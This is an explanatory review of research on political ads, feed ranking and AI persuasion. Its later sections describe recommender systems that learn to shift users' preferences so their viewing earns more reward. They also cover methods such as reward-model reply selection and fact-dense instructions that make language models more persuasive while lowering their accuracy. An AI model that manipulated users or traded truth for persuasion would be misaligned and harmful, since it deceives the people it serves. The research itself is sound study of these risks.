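Political advertisers want something harder to get than a click. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) tested the combined effect of political ads over the last six weeks before the 2020 US presidential election. With Meta's cooperation, they removed political ads from the feeds of randomly chosen participants and replaced them with other ads. The study included 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. The average Facebook user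 in the control group saw 23 political ads a week.

The researchers found no detectable effect on knowledge, polarisation, trust in the election, participation, turnout or support for either candidate. They could rule out effects on knowledge and polarisation larger than 0.043 standard deviations. For comparison, college graduates in the study scored 0.67 standard deviations higher on knowledge than other participants.

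One explanation is that most of the ads were not meant to change people's minds. Democrats mostly saw Democratic ads and Republicans saw Republican ones. Of the presidential ads, 46% were meant to raise donations and 26% to persuade. The timing may also have mattered, since most people have already decided six weeks before a bitterly fought election. Allcott and colleagues accept that ads could have a larger effect earlier in a campaign or in a less polarised country.

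Their result also leaves open whether the ads were worth buying. Ads cost about 2.5 cents per showing, so the average user saw only about $1.39 of extra advertising for their own party. The data are compatible with no benefit and with as many as 30 net votes per $1,000. An earlier study of television ads found about six. As in Lewis and Rao's work, an effect too small to detect can still be large enough to pay for the ad.

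*A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tested much heavier exposure to advertising. Acronym, a left-leaning non-profit, spent $8.9 million over eight months on social media ads against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden. It targeted persuadable voters in five battleground states and kept a random control group. People in the treatment group were shown an average of 754 ads each, at a cost of $4.46 per voter, according to a later correction to the article.

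Overall turnout barely moved, with an estimated fall of 0.06 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.30 to +0.17). Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people leaning towards Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those leaning towards Trump. The difference between the groups was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.036). The study could not measure whether anyone switched candidates.

Geissler, Maarouf and colleagues (2025), in *A Comment on 'A 2 Million-Person, Campaign-Wide Field Experiment'*, reproduced these results from the original data. They also found a larger and statistically significant average effect using a different method, a causal forest. They attribute the difference to the method and don't think it undermines the original findings, but it is a reason not to treat the average effect as exactly zero.

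Clicks and likes can be a poor guide to whether ads change behaviour. *Null Effects of Social Media Ads on Voter Registration* (2023) reports three randomised trials of campaigns to increase voter registration among under-registered groups. The ads reached many people and got fairly high engagement, but had no detectable effect on registrations.

### What testing adds

Small average effects can hide useful differences between ads. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that American campaigns, mostly Democratic, ran in 2018 and 2020 through a company called Swayable. The experiments tested 617 ads on more than 500,000 people, who answered questions about their vote straight after watching. The researchers had the complete archive, so campaigns could not leave out ads that failed.

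In surveys, the average ad raised support by 2.3 percentage points in the 2018 races, 1.2 points in the 2020 congressional and state races, and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. Effects are much smaller in real campaigns, where people scroll past ads and forget them before they vote. The corrections to the article put the ratio of survey effects to campaign effects at about 100 to 1, so an ad that moves 1.5 people in 100 in a survey would move about 1.5 in 10,000 in a real campaign.

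The ads' true effects varied a lot relative to this small average. Their standard deviation was about half the mean, so ads 50% better or worse than average were common. The researchers coded features of each ad, such as whether it was negative, made people angry, cited facts or used ordinary people as speakers. Almost none of these features predicted how well an ad would work, and what worked in one election usually did not work in the next.

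Campaigns therefore gain more from testing than from theories of persuasion. Suppose a Senate campaign has $2 million for ads and each vote costs $200, the figure Hewitt and colleagues use. An average ad would win about 10,000 votes. The campaign could instead spend $150,000 making ten ads and $100,000 testing them on 40,000 people. The remaining $1.75 million would buy 8,750 votes with an average ad, but about 15,600 with the best of the ten. (A real test would sometimes pick the wrong ad, so the expected gain is smaller.)

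In the researchers' simulations, the best strategy was to spend roughly 10% to 13% of the media budget on testing. They assume that differences between ads' effects shrink in the field by the same proportion as the average effect, which their data can't confirm. If they are right, testing also makes money matter more in elections, because finding the best ad helps much only if a campaign can afford to show it to millions. Ad testing has spread since 2020. Swayable claims in *Six insights for building winning campaigns in 2026* that it tested ads for the great majority of congressional campaigns in battleground districts in 2025.

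### Does targeting make ads more persuasive?

The best-known evidence for psychological targeting is a 2017 study by Sandra Matz and colleagues, in which ads matched to personality sold about 50% more than mismatched ones. In its largest experiment, a beauty retailer showed ads designed for extraverts or introverts to audiences whose Facebook likes suggested one trait or the other. The ads reached about 3.1 million people and led to 390 purchases. If the matched and mismatched groups were equal in size, the matched ads led to about 80 more purchases than the mismatched ones.

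Even those 80 may not all come from persuasion. Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson pointed out in 2018 that Facebook's software chose which members of each audience saw each ad, rather than assigning the ads at random, so the matched ads may have reached people who were already more likely to buy. Matz and colleagues replied that this was very unlikely to explain their results. The Facebook experiments described above, which Gordon co-authored, show how large such selection effects can be, but not that selection favoured the matched ads here.

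Ben Tappin and colleagues avoided this problem when they tested political microtargeting in 2023, because they assigned messages themselves in surveys. They first tested a set of messages, then used machine learning to predict which one would work best on each person. In the more favourable of their two studies, this targeting was at least 70% more persuasive on average than simpler strategies. But the advantage appeared mainly on one of two policy issues, and targeting on more than one personal characteristic had no detectable extra benefit. So a campaign may get most of the benefit from knowing one thing about each person, such as which party they support.

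Allcott and colleagues also tested targeting in the field by removing, for one group of Facebook users, only the political ads that campaigns had aimed using their own data, such as uploaded lists of supporters or records of who had visited their website. These made up 62% of all political ads. Removing them had no statistically significant effect after correction for the number of outcomes tested. Together, these studies make it plausible that matching messages to people helps, but give little support to the idea that a detailed psychological profile lets a campaign steer voters.

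### How small effects bring in large revenues

Companies pay so much for ads that change so little partly because small effects add up over many showings. Suppose that one person in 1,000 would buy a product without seeing an ad, and that showing everyone the ad once raises this rate by 5%, the median lift for final steps on Facebook. The ad then causes one extra purchase per 20,000 showings. No viewer would notice a difference that small, but ten billion showings would produce 500,000 extra purchases.

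Whether this is a good deal depends on the price. Lewis and Rao give a range of $1 to $5 per thousand showings for ordinary online display ads:

| Price per 1,000 showings | Total cost | Cost per purchase reported | Cost per purchase caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $10 million | About $1 | $20 |
| $5 | $50 million | About $5 | $100 |

If each purchase earns the advertiser $30, the extra purchases are worth $15 million. The advertiser makes $5 million at the lower price and loses $35 million at the higher one, while the platform gets paid in both cases. The usual report makes the campaign look excellent at either price because it counts all 10.5 million purchases, not just the 500,000 that the ads caused.

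Advertising revenue is weak evidence of influence on behaviour. Lewis and Rao calculated that American advertising, then worth about $173 billion a year, would have to cause $4 to $6 of extra sales per person per day to break even, and they considered it an open question whether it did. They also found that similar companies in the same industry spend vastly different amounts on ads, as one would expect if few of them know what works.

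### Superhuman in scale

None of these experiments shows software beating a good human persuader, because they compare ads with no ads or, like the AdLlama test, one kind of ad with another. One purchase per 5,000 viewers would be a poor result for a salesperson, but human persuaders often do badly too. Kalla and Broockman examined 49 field experiments on campaign contact and found that it almost never persuades meaningful numbers of voters in American general elections. The weak results for political ads may therefore reflect how hard it is to change votes as much as any weakness in the software.

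The case for superhuman scale is much stronger. The median Facebook experiment followed more than seven million people for a month, and a platform can run hundreds at once. It can therefore find and repeat effects so small that no salesperson or canvasser could tell them from chance. The platform uses much of this ability to find people who were going to act anyway, which is profitable but is not persuasion.

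## How much do recommender systems change what people do and believe?

Researchers measure the effects of a feed's ranking by comparing it with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from followed accounts first, or by changing one factor in the ranking. These experiments find clear effects on how much people use a platform and what they see there, but smaller and less consistent effects on political attitudes. Much of the work on lasting changes in what people like relies on theory and simulated users.

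### What ranking adds to time spent

In the Kuaishou tests of new feed models, time in the app rose by about 1% or less, because each test compared one good ranking system with another. Removing the ranking has a larger effect. In late 2020, Andrew Guess and colleagues studied about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, and gave some of them a chronological feed. This "substantially decreased" the time they spent on the platforms, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). Part of that time went to competitors. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that people with the chronological feed spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube.

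Two other changes to the feed had less effect on how much time people spent on Facebook. When the same team removed all reshared posts from some users' feeds, those users spent roughly 5% less time on Facebook than the control group, by Iyer's figures. In another of the 2020 experiments, Facebook showed people far fewer posts from sources that shared their politics, and the time they spent did not change significantly.

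### Habit and self-control

People may spend an hour on an app because they enjoy it, because it has become a habit, or because they fail to stop when they meant to. In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song separated these explanations in an experiment with about 2,000 American adults in 2020. Software on the participants' Android phones recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

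For three weeks, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their app use. The group reduced its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, the group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group for three weeks, and 12 minutes less for the three weeks after that. This is evidence that using the apps is habit-forming.

To measure self-control, the researchers let some participants set daily time limits that they usually could not override on the spot. Nobody was paid to set limits, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept those limits to the end. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 for three weeks of access to the limit-setting tool. People who always stopped when they intended to would have no reason to pay for it.

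Habit makes a self-control problem larger over time. As a rough calculation, take the 22 minutes that people cut with limits, and assume that each cut carries over into later periods as the paid cuts did:

22 × (1 + 19/56 + 12/56 + …) ≈ 42 minutes a day

The dots stand for later periods, in which the carry-over keeps shrinking at the same rate. The full model gives 48 minutes, or 31% of use of these apps. This estimate depends on assumptions about demand and how habits fade, and on the assumption that the limits completely cure self-control problems. If the limits were only a partial cure, the true share would be higher.

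The effect varies widely around the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later summary of the experiment, estimates that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. It puts the cost of this overuse to American social media users at about $20 billion a year. But other estimates put the value of a single platform to its American users at between $50 billion and over $300 billion a year, so people can overuse an app and still be better off with it. The payments improved an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people concentrated better. Happiness, depression and anxiety did not change significantly.

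The participants had volunteered for a study of phone use, and the experiment predated the spread of short videos across most platforms. It also did not isolate the effect of ranking. The measured time included web browsers, and people can form a habit of checking messages from friends without any recommender system. We therefore cannot use the 31% to estimate how much overuse the algorithms cause, which is one of the questions disputed in the current lawsuits over addictive design.

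### Staying because everyone else does

A person with perfect self-control might also use an app she wishes did not exist, if quitting on her own would cut her off from her friends. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this with more than 1,000 American college students in 2023. They asked how much students would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. To encourage honest answers, they drew an offer at random and made it only to students whose answers implied they would accept it. A student who exaggerated would gain nothing and might miss a good offer.

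They then asked about leaving when the other participating students had also received an offer to leave, and about a plan that would deactivate every participant's account at once:

| Average for current users, four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | Need $55 | Need $47 |
| Leave when others have had an offer to leave | Need $39 | Need $37 |
| Everyone leaves together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

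The usual way to value a product looks only at the top row, and it would show that TikTok is worth $55 to the average user. But that figure includes the cost of being left out:

value of using the app = value of the app existing − value of being a non-user while others use it

For TikTok this gives 55 = −24 − (−79), so the average user would lose $79 by staying off TikTok while everyone else used it, compared with a campus without TikTok. For Instagram the loss would be $53.

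By this measure, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would be better off without the platform. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) also reports that 83% of the students who did not use TikTok would pay for everyone to leave it. Many of the users who wanted the platform gone gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. The same method gave a clearly positive value for map apps, so the students were not simply rejecting technology.

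The exact share of trapped users is uncertain. When researchers asked directly, 57% of Instagram users but only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without the platform. The mass deactivation would also go ahead only if two-thirds of the students at a university signed up, and participants in the Instagram study put the chance of that at about 45%. Those who thought it more likely gave even more negative values, so doubts about the plan probably did not cause the negative values. Students may differ from other users, but *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) also found that other people's choices matter. In that later experiment, people valued other social apps substantially more if a ban removed everyone from TikTok than if one user left.

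Heavy use is therefore weak evidence that people like a platform, and equally weak evidence that its algorithm has persuaded them to stay. If all their friends used TikTok, people could be trapped on it even if its feed were chronological.

### Political attitudes on Facebook and Instagram

The chronological feed in the 2020 study reduced the time people spent on the platform and changed what they saw. On Facebook, it cut uncivil content by almost half and raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. After three months, Guess and colleagues found no significant change in political knowledge, disagreement on issues, or dislike of the other party (affective polarisation). Removing reshared posts did not detectably change polarisation either, but people knew less about the news.

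Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested whether feeds polarise people by surrounding them with their own side. In a study of 23,377 users from 24 September to 23 December 2020, Facebook gave the treated users' feeds a lower ranking for friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Like-minded sources made up 36.2% of what the treated users saw (92 posts a day), compared with 53.7% in the control group (143 posts a day).

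None of the eight main measures of attitudes changed detectably, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. An effect of that size would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. This may be partly because only 6.9% of the posts in the typical user's feed were classed as political, so most of the like-minded posts that disappeared were presumably about other things. Users also clicked, liked and commented on the remaining like-minded posts at a higher rate than before, which partly offset the reduction.

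Critics of the Guess study have focused on its timing. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. The experiment therefore compared the chronological feed with an algorithm that restricted misinformation more than usual. Using other Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% in this period.

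That could substantially change one of the study's conclusions. Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content under the algorithm than in the chronological feed. If the emergency changes account for a 24% drop, the normal algorithm would show only about 22% less than the chronological feed (0.591 / 0.76 ≈ 0.78). This estimate is rough because the studies define untrustworthy content differently and the changes did not cover the whole experiment.

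The criticism applies less directly to the results on attitudes, but the finding of no effect on attitudes may also hold only for the feed with the emergency changes in place. Nyhan and colleagues' comparison is less vulnerable to this problem because the changes presumably reached both of their groups.

### Switching the algorithm on at X

Almost everyone in the 2020 experiments had used a ranked feed for years. If a feed has already changed someone's views, a few months without it might not change them back. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) examined the effects of switching the ranked feed on as well as off. This was possible because X let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, and about a quarter of the participants had chosen the chronological one. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned American users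 to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main sample was 4,965 people.

| Change in percentage points | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
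| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the changes in the "on" column are statistically significant, and none in the "off" column are. Switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21) in a conservative direction on an index of all the questions about policy and current news, and raised their engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. Party allegiance and affective polarisation did not change in either direction, which agrees with the Facebook results.

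The researchers trace the difference to the accounts people follow. X's algorithm showed more posts by political activists and about 58% fewer by news organisations than the chronological feed, and it favoured conservative posts over liberal ones. Users who had just moved to it began to follow conservative activists. Their chronological feeds then contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who turns the algorithm off after years of use still follows the accounts it led them to.

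This explanation fits the data well, but others are possible. People who choose a chronological feed are older, more educated and more interested in news, and they may react differently to the same posts. Reweighting the sample to match the other users on such traits did not remove the asymmetry, but it cannot correct for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control. The "on" results also come from only about 1,200 people on one platform in one summer, and mostly reflect changes among Republicans and independents.

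Experiments in which people leave a platform altogether give some further support, because people who leave also stop seeing the accounts they followed. Gauthier and colleagues note that deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced polarisation. Deactivating it before the 2020 election seemed to reduce support for Trump, but the effect missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

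Political posts also made up about half of the X feeds, many times their share on Facebook, although the two studies classified posts differently. A change in ranking on X can therefore alter much more of the political content someone reads.

### Hostile posts, and what users say they want

Researchers are more likely to find an effect on polarisation if they change the posts most likely to cause it. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2024) reports an experiment with 1,256 users of X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. As each participant's feed loaded, a browser extension moved posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to the other party either up or down. After about a week, this had changed how participants felt about the other party.

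The Facebook experiment on like-minded sources changed people's exposure to such posts much less, since uncivil content fell only from 3.15% to 2.81% of what they saw. This may be why a week of reranking on X had an effect that three months of the Facebook experiment did not. However, researchers designed the extension's reranking, so the X experiment did not measure the effect of X's own algorithm.

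*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared posts selected by Twitter's ranking algorithm with posts from a chronological feed by showing users both and asking about each post. The ranked feed contained more angry posts and more attacks on the other side, and users said these made them feel worse about their political opponents. Users also did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm had chosen for them.

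People often respond to things they would rather not see. An angry reply counts as engagement, and in the feed score that X published in 2026, a predicted reply is weighted ten times as heavily as a predicted like. In the time-limit experiment, people also acted against their own preferences, using their phones more than they had planned to.

Ranking by what users say they want would narrow this gap. When Milli and colleagues tried it, users saw fewer angry and partisan posts, but they may also have seen more posts they already agreed with. To reduce hostility without this side effect, a platform needs another signal, such as approval from people who usually disagree with one another, which bridging algorithms use.

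This study measured users' reactions right after they read each post, while the Facebook experiments measured general attitudes weeks or months later. The findings do not contradict each other, because the anger may fade. Milli and colleagues also point out that changing some users' feeds cannot show how ranking affects the people who write the posts. If hostile posts get more attention, politicians and activists may write more of them. Users with a chronological feed would then see them too, so an experiment comparing two groups on the same platform would miss that effect.

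### How a system could gain by changing its users

All these effects could happen without any system learning to cause them. A separate concern is that maximising engagement over many steps creates an incentive to change users.

Suppose a system shows a woman one video about running each evening and gets a point if she watches it to the end. She finishes 60% of race videos and 50% of videos about doping scandals. But a scandal video tonight has a 50% chance of giving her a lasting taste for scandal, and she would then finish 90% of such videos. Tomorrow the system will show whatever she is most likely to finish.

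| Tonight's video | Expected points tonight | Expected points tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race film | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| Scandal clip | 0.50 | 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.75 | 1.25 |

A system that maximises tonight's points picks the race film, which she would also rather watch. If it maximises the two-day total instead, it picks the scandal clip. The clip earns 0.10 points less tonight but has an expected gain of 0.15 tomorrow, because it may change her in a way that makes her viewing easier to predict.

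A longer horizon makes this more attractive. If *q* is the chance that the clip changes her taste and the system plans for *n* evenings, the scandal clip wins when:

*q* × 0.30 × (*n* − 1) > 0.10

The chance *q* must be more than one in three over two evenings, but just over 1% is enough over 30. For this, the system needs only records that connect what people see today with what they watch later, not a theory of her character.

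*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger et al., 2020) explains that a system judged by how accurately it predicts clicks can do better by learning about its users or by changing them so that they are easier to predict. The paper calls the incentive to change users hidden when the system does not act on it. A new learning algorithm or training method can cause the system to start acting on that incentive, even if the designers have not changed the goal.

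In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021) trained a recommender system in a simple simulation of media recommendation. They used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation by trial and error. The system learned to make recommendations that changed the simulated users' preferences to its advantage. They also argue that remedies for similar problems elsewhere in AI do not work for this one.

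Designers could instead try to predict the changes before they release a system. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues train a model of users on past interactions and use it to estimate how a new recommender would change their preferences. They then penalise changes outside a range that they treat as safe, which could be based on how people would change without the recommender. In the running example, a penalty of 0.2 points whenever the woman acquires the new taste would lower the scandal clip's expected total to 1.15, so the race film would score higher. But it is hard to know how her taste would have developed without the system, because the available records come from people whom a recommender has already influenced.

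### From simulated users to real feeds

The simulations show that the strategy can work and that ordinary learning methods can find it. They cannot show how often it would work with real people, because the researchers choose how easily the simulated users change. In the running example, setting *q* to zero would remove the incentive.

Experiments on real feeds have found that exposure has lasting effects. The habit study found that people still used social media less weeks after the payments ended, and the X study found that people kept following accounts they had discovered through the algorithm. A long-horizon system could exploit this kind of carry-over. But neither study shows that a system chose posts because they would change someone, and people can follow an account without acquiring a new taste.

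The published design of X's feed gives some reason to doubt that it plans to change users' tastes to get more response later. It scores each post by adding up predictions of what the user will do with it, which is closer to maximising the immediate response than the total over time. Such a system can still change users' tastes by accident, if the post that gets the best response today happens to have that effect.

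Companies may also reward long-run effects through how they choose between versions of a recommender, not just through what the model is trained to maximise. When Kuaishou compares versions of its feed, for example, it checks how many users come back a week later. If one version brings people back because it has changed what they like, the company could adopt it without knowing why it did better. A platform could test whether maximising long-run engagement changes users' preferences by randomly giving some users a system that maximises engagement over months and others one that maximises only the next response. It could then move both groups to the same neutral feed and compare their choices.

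## Is AI now better than people at persuading?

In experiments using text conversations, language models have been more persuasive than skilled human persuaders, even champion debaters. The earlier experiments on ads and feeds did not make this comparison. The models' advantage seems to come mainly from supplying more information than a person can type. Outside experiments, though, few people have been willing to have these conversations.

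### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

In the first three experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten positions on UK policy. They then chatted by text with a persuader who argued for that position, and rated it again. Software randomly assigned each participant to an AI or a human persuader, and nobody told them which. The typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

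The AIs were commercial models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which the researchers instructed to persuade by providing information. The humans came from four groups:

- Random laypeople were ordinary workers from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies.
- Tournament winners were the top tenth or so of 1,154 Prolific workers who had competed over four rounds to change people's minds.
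- Professional canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.
- Elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They helped choose the issues and spent an average of eight paid hours researching them.

The best performers in each of the three skilled groups could win up to £1,000.

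| Human persuaders | Number | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AIs shifted people by about 13 points on average, for example from 40 to 53. Their average across all three experiments was 3.1 to 6.1 points higher than the debaters' (95% confidence interval). In the experiment that included the debaters, the AIs led by 6.0 points.

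A group average could hide a few brilliant individuals, so the researchers also estimated an effect for each of 275 human persuaders. The largest estimated effect was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI average in the same experiments. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

The researchers then brought back 43 of the debaters for eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and read its instructions. The tool also showed how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards the debaters made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. The AI still led by 4.1 points.

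Making the AI's replies shorter and slower worked much better. The debaters had averaged 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds on each, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6).

### Persuading people to give money

People might move a slider on a survey without being willing to act, so the fourth experiment gave 2,888 participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Eighteen canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity, competed against Claude Opus 4.6 for donations.

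Compared with a conversation about something else, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The AI's lead of 14.7 pence is large relative to its margin of error (11.3 to 18.1). But Linch (2026) points out in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that success in getting people to give fractions of a pound may not carry over to ordinary giving. When the researchers gave participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was still detectable.

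Changing attitudes and getting people to act may also require different methods. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI conversations had sizeable effects on behaviour such as signing petitions, but the effects on attitudes and actions were not correlated. Conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to act. For the donation experiment, Hackenburg's team therefore told the AI to stick to facts about what each donation achieves.

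### Other comparisons with people

Older results were less one-sided. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, from December 2025, pooled seven studies and found no significant average difference between models and people. Some of those studies used older models or had the model write a single message rather than hold a conversation.

Newer work by other teams mostly favours AI. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with a real campaign video in favour of lower college fees for illegal immigrants. The chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points and the video by 13.5. But the video lasted a minute at most, while a typical chat had seven turns and over 600 words from the AI. The comparison can help a campaign choose between the two formats, but it doesn't show which is more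 persuasive per minute.

In an experiment before the 2024 US election, a chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale (AIhub, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction*, 2026). This is roughly four times the effect of typical political ads, although the ad figure comes from earlier studies with other participants.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants questions that had correct answers, mostly on physics, probability and logic. Participants answered, discussed some of the questions with an adviser, and could then change their answers. They trusted AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time.

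### What makes a model more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on which features of a model affect how well it persuades. The experiments covered 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The researchers varied the models' size, post-training (further training after a model has learned from general text), instructions and information about the user.

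| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing used to train the model | +1.59 |
| GPT-4o with OpenAI's post-training of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 |
| A reward model choosing each reply, with open models | +2.32 |
| The same, with commercial models | +0.63 |
| Further training on 9,000 successful conversations | +0.26 (not significant) |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to persuade | +2.29 |
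| Personal information about the user | +0.43 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, yet the gap in persuasiveness between them is larger than the 3.19 points that the researchers predict from a hundredfold increase in computing. OpenAI's methods are secret, so nobody outside the company knows which change caused the gap.

No version of personalisation added more than 1 point, even the most elaborate, in which the researchers gave the reward model a person's age, gender, education, politics, trust in AI and reasons for their opinion. This fits the evidence on ads, where detailed psychological profiles also had little proven benefit.

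Other popular techniques did worse than a plain instruction to be persuasive. These included moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which starts by drawing out the other person's views. Models were 41% to 52% more persuasive in conversation than when they wrote a 200-word message.

### How a reward model picks a reply

The reward model in this study works much like the one that selects videos for Kuaishou's feed. The researchers trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict, from the conversation so far, how much a person's opinion would have changed by the end. They trained it on 56,283 conversations for which they knew the change in opinion.

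Suppose a language model is arguing for a higher minimum wage, and a café owner writes that she would have to fire someone. The language model drafts 12 possible replies, and the reward model predicts how much she would agree after reading each one. One reply tells a story about a struggling waiter and scores 51. Another concedes her point and scores 52, and a third cites studies of job losses after earlier increases and scores 54. (The scores are invented.) She sees only the third reply, because it scored highest. When she answers, the process repeats with 12 new drafts.

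In symbols, if *h* is the conversation so far and *y*₁ to *y*₁₂ are the drafts, the system sends the draft with the highest predicted effect *r*(*h*, *y*). A rough formula shows what this can gain. If the drafts' true effects have a standard deviation of *s*, and the predictions have a correlation of ρ with those effects, then under the usual bell-curve assumptions:

expected gain per reply = ρ × *s* × *m*

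Here *m* is how far the best draft lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is about 1.63 for 12 drafts and 1.87 for 20, so the gain grows slowly as drafts are added. The gain disappears if the drafts are equally good. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this as one reason commercial models benefited less, since their drafts may be more alike.

The method needs few enough resources to make misuse a concern. It raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

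### The number of claims

Most of the changes that made models more persuasive also led them to make more checkable claims. In the 2025 study, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions.

The later contest with human experts fits this pattern. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in effect. After adjusting for that number, Hackenburg and colleagues detected no difference in effect between AI and human persuaders.

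Information may not explain everything. Chen and colleagues tried the same instruction to use facts and found no overall benefit. It slightly raised Claude Sonnet 4's persuasive effect but cut GPT-4.1's from 17.1 percentage points to 12.7. The instruction may not have helped overall because newer models already supply plenty of facts without it, but that would not explain why GPT-4.1 became less persuasive.

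Slowing the AI down changed the number of facts it gave, but it also led participants to rate the AI as more human-like. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less, and the AI persuaded them more. If long, instant replies revealed the AI in the contest with experts, some of its lead may have come from participants arguing back less.

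### The cost in accuracy

When the models made more claims, they often made more false ones. Overall, 81% of the claims in the 2025 study were accurate, according to an AI fact-checker whose ratings closely matched those of professionals. Telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts lowered its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. That version's share of accurate claims was also 12.5 percentage points lower than that of the less persuasive August 2024 version. Selecting replies with the reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

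The combinations of model, instructions and training that the researchers predicted would persuade best had an average effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. In conversations using these combinations, 29.7% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average.

The falsehoods do not seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a model to make up information, its claims became less accurate but not more persuasive. Models may make false claims because they have to produce dozens of facts in a few minutes and run out of good ones.

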